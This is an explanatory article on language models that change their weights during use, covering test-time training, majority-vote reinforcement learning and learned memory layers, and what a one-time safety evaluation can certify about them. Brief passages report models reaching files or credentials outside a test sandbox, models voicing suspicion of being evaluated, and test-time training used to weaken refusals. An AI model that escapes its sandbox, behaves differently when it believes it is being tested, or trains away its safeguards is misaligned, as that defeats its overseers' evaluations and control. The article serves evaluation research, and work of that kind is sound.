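# Models that change their weights during use: what a one-time evaluation can certify

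## What does a pre-deployment evaluation assume about the model?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets the weights, which then determine how the network responds to any input. Developers of chatbots and coding assistants normally stop adjusting the weights before release, so everyone who uses a given version uses the same fixed weights. Researchers are also building systems that keep adjusting their weights during use, by training on the current question, writing to a learned memory, or learning from what users accept and reject.

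Safety testing developed around models with fixed weights. Before a model's release, the developer and sometimes an outside body measure what it can do and how it responds to harmful requests. This pre-deployment evaluation takes place once per version, and companies and governments then treat the results as a description of that version for as long as it stays in use.

### How training changes a weight

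The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science of general-purpose AI, describes a network as layers of connected nodes, with each weight setting the strength of one connection. When the network makes a mistake during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the mistake smaller.

Suppose the network multiplies its input x by a weight w, which starts at 0.5. The training example has an input of 2 and a target, or correct answer, of 3. The network predicts 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is too low by 2. A loss function turns this error into a single score that training is meant to reduce. Squaring the error gives a loss of 4.

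The next quantity is the gradient, which measures how fast the loss changes as w changes. For a squared loss it equals 2 × x × (prediction − target), here 2 × 2 × (1 − 3) = −8. The minus sign means that raising w lowers the loss. The algorithm moves the weight against the gradient by a small multiple called the step size, say 0.1:

new w = 0.5 − 0.1 × (−8) = 1.3

The network now predicts 2.6, and the loss has dropped from 4 to 0.16. A second step on the same example would raise w to 1.46 and lower the loss to about 0.006. Training a language model repeats this operation across billions of weights, usually with the next fragment of a text as the target.

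The calculation needs an input, a target and a loss, and it doesn't depend on whether the model has been released. A server could run it in the middle of a conversation if it had a target, and finding one is much of the work in designing a system that learns during use. The update rule is the full procedure that turns current weights and new data into new weights.

The step also changed the network's output for the input 1 from 0.5 to 1.3, although the training example contained no information about that input. If 0.5 was correct, the network has lost something it had learned. Large networks spread what they have learned over many weights, and any one step does less damage to them, but the problem remains. Researchers call its severe form catastrophic forgetting.

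### Fine-tuning and safety training

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers pre-train a large model on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then refine it in post-training, which takes far less computation. One common method, supervised fine-tuning, continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as radiological images. Another, reinforcement learning, rewards some outputs and penalises others, often according to human preferences.

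Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small added set. For example, a layer might have a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA might add two thin grids, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096, which together hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as the original. Multiplying the thin grids produces a full-size grid, and the network computes with the sum of that grid and the original. Deleting the addition restores the starting weights exactly, so LoRA is convenient for updates that may need to be undone. While the addition is in place, though, the model's behavior depends on the sum.

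The share of weights that an update changes is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour changes. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a blog post by Rikiya Takehi, Omar Khattab and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which the large model GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights. The small model's score on a 500-problem mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. An edit that small probably exposed ability the model already had, but users would still have found that the model behaved very differently.

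Safety training uses the same methods as the rest of post-training. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests and to answer others carefully, which further adjusts the same weights that hold its knowledge of grammar, chemistry and programming. Fazl Barez's essay *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) states that there is therefore no firewall between "safety weights" and "capability weights".

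Experiments in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) support this. The team looked for directions in the space of weights that affected only safety. They subtracted a model's weights before alignment training from its weights afterwards and extracted the main directions of the difference. If those directions affected only safety, blocking later updates along them should protect the refusals and leave new skills intact. The team fine-tuned models on mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples, then removed the part of the update that lay along those directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did accuracy in mathematics, and accuracy fell faster than when they removed random directions. They conclude that safety is "highly entangled" with general learning. Designers of update rules today cannot simply shield the refusals from change and train the rest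 of the model. The evidence comes from five open models of up to seven billion weights, and the team looked only for linear directions, so a more complicated separation could exist.

### Train, freeze, evaluate, deploy

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay divides the life of a current language model into four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Once the developer stops training, the weights no longer change, so users get the same model that evaluators tested. The developer may meanwhile collect feedback and train a successor, but the successor goes through its own freeze and evaluation before it replaces the old version.

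The habit extends beyond language models. *Position* (2026), a paper on deployed reinforcement learning, describes a train-then-fix pattern in which most systems learn nothing after release until their performance degrades and somebody retrains them. The paper argues against this pattern because many of these systems keep receiving a usable signal after release. Recommendation systems record what people click on, ride-sharing platforms record which rides are completed, and coding assistants can count how many suggestions a programmer accepts. The chance to learn from that signal is a large part of why developers might want weights that keep changing.

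Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers seven areas, including biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and the handling of harmful requests. Training produces a series of snapshots, or copies of the weights at particular moments, and the card reports results from the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise. Fable and Mythos have identical weights, but Fable's safeguards block more requests in risky fields. Anthropic used the results to make decisions about release. It judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as the previous version.

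The cycle started again within about ten weeks, when Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presented another pair of products built on one underlying model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) names three outside organisations that tested that model before release: the UK AI Security Institute, which is a government body, and the evaluators METR and Frontier Design. The article also reports that Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment that the model is supposed to stay inside. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The rate fell by a factor of more than twelve over two releases. A new release usually involves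 far more training than an update made during use, so these figures cannot be used to estimate the effect of a small update. But they do show that a result like this applies to one set of weights and cannot be assumed to hold for the next model with the Mythos name.

### From the tested model to the model in use

Evaluators observe how a model behaves in a test and must make two inferences to predict how it will behave with the public.

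One assumption is that, with its weights held constant, the model will behave on the prompts people actually type as it did on the test prompts. This is hard to establish even for a model whose weights never change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which pre-deployment tests often overstate how useful a system will be in practice, because they leave out much of the complexity of real work. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

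The other inference is from the weights tested to the weights in use. The starting weights, θ₀, are the weights at evaluation and release. If the model is frozen, every later user also gets θ₀, so the inference is trivially sound. Evaluators seldom state the assumption that the weights stay the same because they haven't needed to check it. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, May 2026) divides this assumption into temporal invariance, which means that the same input produces the same distribution of outputs next month as today, and user invariance, which means that it does so for one person as for another. Individual answers still vary because a language model picks its words partly at random.

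Some evaluators test more than one version of a model. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that developers also test fine-tuned snapshots and snapshots without harmlessness training, which gives some idea of what a user with fine-tuning access could produce. Anthropic also has outside testers examine different iterations of a model. Each of these tests still covers a particular fixed set of weights. When a model runs on a company's servers, outsiders also largely have to trust that its weights have not changed since the evaluation, because developers disclose little about how often they update deployed models.

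### Four levels of continual learning

Continual learning means learning from experience after release while keeping what was learned before. A system can do this without changing its weights, and much of the confusion about whether today's products "learn" comes from failing to distinguish the different mechanisms. Pacchiardi and colleagues classify these mechanisms by where the system stores what it has learned, starting from a frozen baseline and adding three levels.

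| Level | What changes during use | How long the change lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | No change to last | A model that treats every query independently |
| In-context | The text in the context window, which is the input the model can read at one time | Until the session ends | A chatbot that takes earlier turns of a conversation into account |
| Storage-based | An external store that the system writes to and reads from | Across sessions | Chatbot memory, or an agent's notes files |
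| Parameter-based | The weights, or other parameters of the system | Across sessions | Research systems that train on what they meet after release |

Suppose a programmer tells a coding assistant that a software library has renamed one of its functions. A frozen system uses the old name again on the next query. An in-context system gets the name right until the programmer closes the session. A system with an external store can save a note and look it up the following week. A parameter-based system runs gradient steps on the correction and then uses the new name without a stored note.

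In mathematical terms, the system has an internal state z, which may include the conversation so far, stored memories and the weights. After each turn, an update mechanism computes a new z from the input, the output and any feedback from the environment. The system draws its answer to an input x from a probability distribution p(· | z, x), which depends on both z and x. In a frozen system z never changes, so the distribution depends on x alone.

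In this scheme, a frozen system has no means of adaptation, so hardly any chatbot qualifies. More commonly, a frozen model is one whose weights do not change between deliberate releases, even if the system around it has a long context window and a large memory. Only parameter-based learning changes the network that the evaluators tested. In-context and storage-based learning change the text it reads, and evaluators can test for some of that in advance. Anthropic's card, for example, reports results from conversations of many turns.

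Pacchiardi and colleagues focus on systems that adapt automatically, and they want evaluators to study the whole path such a system may follow. They leave out one-off changes, such as a customer's fine-tuning run or a developer's new version, because a person decides on each of those and could order a new test at the same time.

### Reset or persistent, shared or per-user

The definition of parameter-based learning requires the weight change to last across sessions. Some systems discard the change instead. In test-time training, for example, the model usually updates its weights on the input or on related data while answering, and then a reset restores the starting weights. A persistent update remains for later sessions or for other users. In the single-weight example, a reset returns w to 0.5 before the next question, while a persistent update leaves it at 1.3, and the next gradient step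 starts from there.

A preprint of November 2026 by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors shows why it matters whether weight changes carry over between sessions. According to The Rio Times, a model with 27 billion weights had access to its own weights and edited some of them, with conventional training tools switched off. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Eight reported sessions produced three submitted edits and five withdrawals, and the newspaper found no independent replication. Every session began from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. If each session had started from the previous session's result, the same procedure would have produced a chain of models, each further from the one that had been tested.

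Updates also differ in whom they affect. A developer can pool all users' experience into one shared model or keep separate weights for each user, perhaps as a small LoRA addition per account. Suppose one user supplies the earlier example, with input 2 and target 3, and a second user supplies the same input with target 0. If each user has a separate copy, the first user's weight moves from 0.5 to 1.3 and the second user's moves to 0.1. Neither update affects the other copy, but the evaluators tested one model and there are now two, and a service with a million accounts could have a million.

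When two users share one model's weights, each user's data changes what the other receives. If the first user's example arrives first, the weight goes to 1.3 and then to 0.26. If the second user's example arrives first, the weight goes to 0.1 and then to 1.22. The starting weight, the update rule and the two examples are the same in both cases, so the final weights differ only because of the order.

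In a reset system, the weights in use are therefore always within a few updates of θ₀, though each question may change them differently. In a persistent system, the number of updates has no natural limit. The accumulated change in behaviour relative to the starting weights is called drift. Before release, an evaluator can examine θ₀ as closely as time allows and may know the update rule, but the data that users will supply do not yet exist. Suppose the evaluator finds that the model at θ₀ refuses 99 out of 100 harmful requests, and that a thousand updates later the service is running on weights θ₁₀₀₀, which nobody has tested. What can the evaluator conclude about the model at θ₁₀₀₀ from the result at θ₀?

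## How can a model train on a question before answering it?

The weights in use stay closest to the tested ones when a system returns to its starting weights after every answer. Test-time training usually works this way, in five steps:

1. A question arrives while the model has its starting weights.
2. The system builds a small training set from the question.
3. It runs a few gradient steps on that set.
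4. The model answers with the changed weights.
5. The system discards the changes and restores the starting weights.

Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, write the update as

θ' = T(θ, D; λ)

Here θ stands for the weights before the question arrives, and D for the adaptation data, the training set from the second step. The settings λ include the step size and the number of gradient steps. The training procedure T takes θ, D and λ as inputs and returns the weights θ'.

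In the earlier single-weight example, θ is 0.5, D holds the one training example, λ is one step of size 0.1, and T returns 1.3. After the reset, the next question starts from the weights that evaluators tested, but the model trains again before answering, so each answer comes from untested weights.

Most of the design work goes into D, because a question normally comes without the answer that would serve as its target.

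### Origins in image recognition

The modern form of the method dates from 2020, when Yu Sun and colleagues used it to adapt an image classifier to pictures unlike those in its training set. They took the training target from the picture itself, which researchers call self-supervision. For example, a system can hide part of a picture and train the network to fill it in, so nobody has to label the picture. The network uses many of the same weights for filling in and for classifying, so training on one task can improve performance on the other.

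In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to locally weighted regression, a statistical method from the 1970s that fits a model to the stored examples nearest each query. They argue that a model with fixed weights has to be good at every input it might receive, which limits how good it can be at any one, while a model that trains after the question arrives has to prepare only for that question.

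### Puzzles with a few worked examples

Some questions come with worked examples, which can supply the missing targets. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) tested this on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows two to seven pairs of coloured grids. A single unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid. A language model can read the pairs in its context window and attempt the new grid without training on them, but models in 2024 mostly did badly at this.

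The team built D by leaving out one pair at a time. For a puzzle with pairs A, B and C, the system makes a practice puzzle in which A and B are the examples and the output of C is the answer. It makes two more by leaving out A and then B instead. It then creates variants of these puzzles, all with known answers, by rotating and flipping the grids, swapping colours and reordering the pairs.

The team trained a separate LoRA addition for each ARC puzzle, with D capped at 250 practice puzzles. They went through D twice, using two practice puzzles per gradient step, for at most 250 updates. A hundred ARC puzzles took about 12 hours on one NVIDIA A100 graphics processor, or roughly seven minutes each, including the time to produce the answers.

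A model with eight billion weights solved 18.3% of the public evaluation puzzles without test-time training and 47.1% with it. The team had already fine-tuned the model on artificial puzzles before both tests. For the higher figure, the model also attempted rotated and flipped versions of each puzzle and the system took a vote among the results, so some of the gain probably comes from the voting. The public puzzles may also have leaked into the model's original training data. A combination of this approach and another team's program-writing method solved about 62% of the public puzzles, but only 47.5% of a set that the benchmark's organisers withhold.

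BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark of 27 reasoning tasks written mostly in ordinary language, gives a cleaner comparison because the team used no voting there. Given ten worked examples per task, an eight-billion-weight model scored 50.5% when it only read them and 57.8% when it also trained on them, so the weight update improved accuracy beyond what reading alone achieved. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points or more on some tasks, such as matching brackets, but fell from 85.7% to 80.4% on Boolean expressions.

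On a sample of 80 ARC puzzles, a smaller model solved 55% fewer when Akyürek and colleagues left the rotations and other transformations out of D. It solved 24% fewer when all the puzzles shared one LoRA addition, and they suspect that the puzzles pulled the shared weights in conflicting directions. Sharing helped on BIG-Bench Hard because many of its tasks have skills in common.

Test-time training is no longer needed for a high score on this benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1. General-purpose models that reason at length before answering now score close to the maximum. Akyürek and colleagues list OpenAI's o3 at 82.8%, and the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports 97.5% for that model. The comparison of one model with and without updates is still informative because it isolates the effect of a few minutes of training.

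### Voting in place of an answer key

Most questions arrive without worked examples. Test-time reinforcement learning, the method in *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), uses the model's own answers instead. It samples 64 answers to a question and assumes that the most common one is correct. Each answer that matches it earns a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. The system trains on 32 of the 64, adjusting the weights to make the rewarded answers more likely.

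Suppose the correct answer to a question is 12, and the model gives ten answers: 15 five times, 12 three times, and 9 and 20 once each. Because 15 is the most common answer, it wins the vote. The five answers of 15 earn a reward of 1 each, and the other five, including the three correct ones, earn 0, so the average reward is 0.5.

For this calculation, the model is a list of scores, one per answer. Raising an answer's score by s multiplies its share by eˢ, and all the shares are then rescaled to total 100%. The standard update changes each score by step size × the answer's share × (its reward − the average reward). With a step size of 1, the score for 15 rises by 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, and the score for 12 changes by 0.3 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.15.

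| Answer | Reward | Share at the start | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (wrong) | 1 | 50% | 59% | 67% |
| 12 (correct) | 0 | 30% | 24% | 18% |
| 9 (wrong) | 0 | 10% | 9% | 7% |
| 20 (wrong) | 0 | 10% | 9% | 7% |

The model has become more confident in a mistake without receiving any new information, and the next vote will be more lopsided. If the correct answer, 12, had received the five votes, the same arithmetic would have raised its probability from 50% to 67%. A real model has no separate score for each answer, and updating its weights on one question also affects its answers to others, but the reward pushes in the same direction.

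*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle as a failure mode of the method and proposes checking the majority answer with an external tool. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) finds more generally that rewarding the majority answer strengthens whatever behaviour already dominates, including refusal or compliance when the data contains harmful requests.

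The method produced large gains in Zuo and colleagues' experiments even though the majority answer was sometimes wrong. They trained the model on all the questions in a benchmark, without the answers, and then tested it on the same questions. For AIME 2024, a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition, they ran 80 training episodes. If each episode is one pass through the questions, the model sampled 5,120 answers per question. They needed only 10 episodes for the larger MATH-500 set, and ran everything on eight A100 processors. Khattar and colleagues repeated the method on another set of competition problems, using 250 updates with eight questions in each.

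Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with seven billion weights, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024. On the same test, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 4.6% to 10.0%, and Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to zero. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

On one benchmark, a typical single answer after training was over 20 points more accurate than the original model's majority vote, so the gains there came from more than learning to give the original majority answer every time. The votes improved during training because the system took each new vote with the updated model. Training on one benchmark also raised scores on others, so an update affected answers well beyond the questions that prompted it.

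The gains were smaller where the model started out weaker. When Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 by difficulty, a 1.5-billion-weight model gained 45 points on the easiest questions and 17 on the hardest. Its answers to the easiest questions also shrank from an average of 2,339 tokens, or word fragments, to 624. Answers were limited to 3,072 tokens, so part of the improvement may come from answers that were previously cut off and now finish.

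Zuo and colleagues attribute the method's tolerance of wrong votes to what they call a "lucky hit", in which a wrong answer correctly receives a reward of 0 because it differs from the wrong answer that won the vote. Early in training on AIME 2024, the vote found the correct answer for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. In the ten-answer example, only the answers 9 and 20 receive the correct reward, but the model's real errors were far more scattered, and its most frequent answer made up just 16.6% of its predictions. Even if most rewards are correct, whenever the vote is wrong, every reward of 1 goes to a wrong answer.

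If the model's most likely answer is wrong, taking more samples only makes the vote more certain to choose it. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a majority can reflect a systematic bias, especially on complex problems. The method in *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only under strict criteria and trains the model away from answers it classifies as unlikely to be right. Researchers still lack a formal account of when self-generated labels are reliable, according to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

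Zuo and colleagues use one set of updated weights to answer the entire benchmark, rather than resetting the model after each question. They regard the method as a step towards learning from continuous streams of experience. A developer could use the same update rule and reset the model after every question, after every batch, or never.

### Long training on one hard problem

Voting can reward a mistake because nothing outside the model checks the answer. Formal mathematics provides such a check. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which software verifies every step. An invalid proof therefore cannot count as a success, however often the model produces it.

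AlphaProof first trained on about 80 million formal problems. When it can't solve a problem by searching for a proof, it generates variants of that problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and resumes reinforcement learning on those. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that D, the set of training problems, now consists only of the target problem and its variants. D can still be very large, and Hubert and colleagues describe millions of variants.

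AlphaProof's training on each problem is measured in TPU-days, where one TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day. Many new solutions appeared within the first 50 TPU-days per problem, and the training continued into the hundreds. With this training, AlphaProof solved an additional 15% of the problems in each of two benchmarks, drawn from the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam competition, compared with a 12-hour search on one chip. At the 2024 Olympiad, it solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest of the competition, after days of computation.

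It is unclear how much of the 15-point gain came from changing the weights and how much from using more compute. Fifty TPU-days is already a hundred times the compute of the 12-hour search. Lengthening the search from two minutes to 12 hours had added more than 10 points, so a much longer search with fixed weights might have closed part of the gap.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues made the comparison with an equal number of attempts. Their method, TTT-Discover, trains OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on a single problem for which a program can score any proposed solution. In each of 50 rounds, the model makes 512 attempts and the system takes one gradient step on a LoRA addition. A full run of 25,600 attempts costs about $500 on Tinker, a commercial training service from Thinking Machines.

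TTT-Discover aims to find one excellent solution, even if the average attempt gets worse, so it uses a different training objective from ordinary reinforcement learning. Suppose three attempts score 1, 2 and 3. Ordinary reinforcement learning compares each score with the average of 2, so it discourages the worst attempt, encourages the best and leaves the middle one alone. TTT-Discover weights each attempt by e^(βR), where R is its score and β controls how heavily the best attempts count. With β = 2, the three weights are 0.05, 0.35 and 2.60 times their average. Subtracting 1 gives −0.95, −0.65 and +1.60, and the negative values mean that training discourages the middle attempt as well as the worst.

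TTT-Discover also starts many attempts from good earlier solutions. The team tested this separately from the weight updates on a competition to write the fastest version of a program for a graphics processor. The best running times, in microseconds, were:

| | Builds on earlier solutions | Starts from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| With weight updates | 1,203 | 5,274 |
| Without weight updates | 2,061 | 5,352 |

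Weight updates made almost no difference when every attempt began from scratch. When attempts built on earlier solutions, the updates cut the time by about 40%, and the system beat the best human entry of 1,371 microseconds. Each of the system's times is the best result of a run, and the researchers acknowledge that more tuning could have helped the weaker versions.

Updates contributed less on some other problems. One task was to lower an upper bound on a constant in a long-standing problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model beat the previous record of 0.380924 even with fixed weights, reaching 0.380906 in 25,600 independent attempts, and it reached 0.380876 with updates. On a task of removing noise from biological data, TTT-Discover scored 0.71, compared with 0.62 for independent attempts and 0.70 for OpenEvolve, which improves the prompts of a fixed model. TTT-Discover set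 no record on a second graphics-processor competition or on packing circles into a square. It also needs a score that rises gradually, so it can't yet train on problems where an attempt is either right or wrong.

### Use in products

Few-shot test-time training and majority-vote training are research methods, and the evidence for them comes from benchmark runs on open models. AlphaProof is also a research system. The paper *Aristotle* (2025) describes the closest case to product use, a theorem prover from the company Harmonic. When Harmonic deploys the prover at large scale, it alternates between attempting a problem and retraining the model on records of the failed search. Before the 2025 Olympiad, the company found that retraining let the prover solve difficult problems that the base model could not solve with the same search budget, and it used the method again in its Olympiad evaluation.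 These uses do not show that an ordinary customer's request triggers retraining.

These methods are unlikely to be used in chatbots, largely because they take too much time and money. Few people would wait seven minutes for a reply while a processor trains the model, and few everyday questions justify spending $500. But a company that runs the same program on thousands of processors could easily recover that sum from a faster version.

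Customers can also set up test-time training on a hosted model themselves, even if its provider has never offered it as a feature. The code for TTT-Discover is public, and Tinker is open to paying users. Antonelli and colleagues ran test-time training through a commercial fine-tuning service for less than two dollars, in experiments that weakened a model's refusals.

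## How do learned memory modules change weights while a model reads?

Some designs train part of the network as it reads, whereas few-shot training and majority-vote training both run a separate training job before the model answers. Some of the network's layers contain a memory whose weights change after every token or block of tokens, so the network has different weights at the end of a long document than at the start. These designs need no worked examples or votes, because the text supplies the training targets.

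### Memory in place of a growing list

Most language models are Transformers, which use attention to look back at earlier text. For every token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers called a key, a value and a query. The key works like a label, the value holds content, and the query describes what information to look for. The layer keeps the key and value of every earlier token. It compares the current query with all the keys and returns a blend of the values whose keys match best. Recall is nearly perfect, but each new token takes more computation than the last. Recurrent networks avoid this growth by compressing all earlier text into a state of fixed size, but they lose detail on long texts.

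Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, proposed making that state a small neural network and compressing what the model reads into it by gradient descent. Their test-time training (TTT) layer trains the small network to return each token's value when given its key. This network's weights are the memory, which stays the same size however much the model reads.

Fast weights are weights that change as each piece of input arrives. Training sets the other parameters, called slow weights, before release, and they stay fixed during use. *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) traces the idea to a 1987 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut and to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1992.

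### Forgetting in a memory of two numbers

A memory m of just two numbers is enough to show how such a layer stores and loses information. To look up a key k, the memory multiplies the matching entries of m and k and adds the results, written m·k. The loss for a key k with value v is ½(m·k − v)², and its gradient is (m·k − v)k. With a step size of 1, the update is:

new m = m − (m·k − v)k

The memory m starts at (0, 0). The first fact has the key (1, 0) and the value 2. The memory returns 0 for this key, which is 2 too low, so the update adds 2 × (1, 0) and m becomes (2, 0). The memory now returns the correct value, 2, for this key.

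The second fact has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value 1. The memory returns 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 for this key, which is 0.2 too high. The update subtracts 0.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.12, 0.16), and m becomes (1.88, −0.16). The second key now returns 1.88 × 0.6 − 0.16 × 0.8 = 1, but the first key returns 1.88 instead of 2. The update has partly overwritten the first fact, although the second fact did not contradict it.

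The loss occurs because the two keys overlap. A second key of (0, 1) would have left the first fact intact, but a memory of two numbers has room for only two keys that don't overlap. Larger memories have more room, but a long enough text still fills them. The result also depends on the order of the updates, as in the earlier single-weight example.

The published layer DeltaNet uses this rule, with a grid of numbers in place of m. Sun and colleagues note that DeltaNet is equivalent to the simplest form of their own layer when that form is updated one token at a time and lacks two stabilising components.

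### Inner and outer loops

A model with TTT layers goes through two nested training processes. The inner loop runs whenever the model reads, including after release. For each token xₜ, the layer takes a gradient step on its fast weights W and then uses the new weights to answer the token's query:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η∇ℓ(Wₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Here ℓ is the error in recalling the token's value from its key, ∇ℓ is the gradient of that error, and η is the step size.

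The outer loop runs only before release. It trains the rest of the network to predict the next token, as in any language model. It also learns the starting fast weights W₀, the step size for each kind of token, and the calculations that turn a token into a key, a value and a query. To improve W₀, the outer loop must calculate how a small change in W₀ would alter the predictions after many inner updates. This requires taking gradients of gradients, which slows training.

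The outer loop therefore determines the starting point and the update rule. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) makes the same distinction between slow weights, which are fixed at inference, and fast weights, which are updated on each sequence.

In principle the inner loop takes one step per token, but this is slow because each step depends on the previous one. Sun and colleagues sped it up by computing the gradients for 16 tokens at a time from the same weights. They also tried treating a whole sequence of 2,048 tokens as one group, which in effect allows only one step away from W₀. In a model with 125 million weights, switching from one group to groups of 16 cut perplexity from 14.05 to 12.35. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, so lower is better. No other change in that comparison helped as much, which suggests that the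 benefit depends on updating the weights repeatedly.

The team trained models of 125 million to 1.3 billion weights and compared them with a Transformer and with Mamba, a modern recurrent network. At about 2,000 tokens of context, the simpler TTT layer performed about as well as both. On book-length text, Mamba stopped improving with extra context after about 16,000 tokens, while the TTT layers and the Transformer kept improving up to 32,000. The version with a two-layer network as its memory made the best use of long texts but ran slowly, and the researchers left open whether its benefits justified the time.

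### Surprise, momentum and forgetting in Titans

If every update overwrites a little of what came before, the design has to control how strongly each token writes and how quickly old material fades. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, a paper from Google Research, handle this with two equations. Writing M for the memory's weights and g for the gradient of its error on the current token, they are:

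Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − γₜgₜ

The gradient gₜ measures surprise and is large when the memory returns a value far from the right one. The coefficient γₜ sets how much of the gradient to write into the memory. The term ηₜSₜ₋₁ is momentum, which carries over part of the previous update. It is meant to help the memory store the tokens just after a surprising one, which may produce small gradients even though they belong to the same event. The forgetting gate αₜ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks the old memory before the new material is added. The network computes γₜ, ηₜ and αₜ from the current token, so the slow weights determine how each token changes the fast ones.

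In the two-number memory, m is (2, 0) after the first fact, and the gradient for the second is (0.12, 0.16). A forgetting gate of 0.1 without momentum gives m = (1.68, −0.16), so the first key returns 1.68 and the second returns 0.88. Momentum of 0.1 without a gate gives m = (2.08, −0.16), so the keys return 2.08 and 1.12. Both additions make recall of these two facts worse, but they help on long texts, where the memory would otherwise fill up. Removing the forgetting gate from the team's memory module lowered its long-context accuracy from 92.7% to 85.6%, and removing momentum instead lowered it to 87.1%.

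The gate also shrinks the contribution of the memory's starting weights, M₀. With a constant gate of 0.01, that contribution would fall to 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7% of its original size, after 500 tokens. Real gates vary from token to token, but within a page or two the memory's contents could depend almost entirely on the text the model has read. The attention layers and the other slow weights stay the same as when the evaluators tested them.

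Titans combines this memory with attention over a limited stretch of recent text. The models trained for the paper had 170 million to 760 million weights. At the largest size, the two best versions averaged 52.5% on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with 48.6% for a Transformer and 51.4% for the strongest earlier hybrid of recurrence and attention. The gap was far wider on "needle in a haystack" tests, which hide a short item in a long irrelevant text. One version of Titans found a hidden number in 16,000 tokens 97.4% of the time, compared with 4.4% for a model with TTT layers and 0% for Mamba 2. The paper also claims that Titans can handle contexts of more than two million tokens.

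*Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that these results are difficult to reproduce because the original paper came without code and left several design choices unclear. The 2025 paper therefore presents a lightweight version of the model, built from the published description.

### Hope and memories that update at different speeds

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach from one memory to several that change at different rates. It describes an ordinary Transformer as having only the fastest and slowest rates. Attention takes in every new token immediately, while the feed-forward layers, which store much of what the model learned in pre-training, never change during use. The paper uses a chain of feed-forward blocks to add rates between these extremes, with each block's weights updated on their own schedule.

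Suppose one block updates every 512 tokens and another every 2,048. Each adds up its gradients over its own period and then takes a single step. Over an 8,192-token document, the faster block changes 16 times and the slower one four times. The faster block both adapts and forgets more quickly. If it overwrites useful information, the slower block may still hold that information, and training links the blocks' starting weights in a way that can pass it back to the faster block.

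The team's model, Hope, places this chain after a modified Titans memory. In Titans, the slow weights that compute keys, values, step sizes and forgetting gates stay fixed after release. Hope turns those calculations into memories too, so they change as the model reads, and each one generates its own training targets. Only the calculation of the query stays fixed. An evaluator of Titans therefore knows how a token will be turned into a key and a step size, while in Hope this depends on what the model has already read. The formula behind all the updates stays the same.

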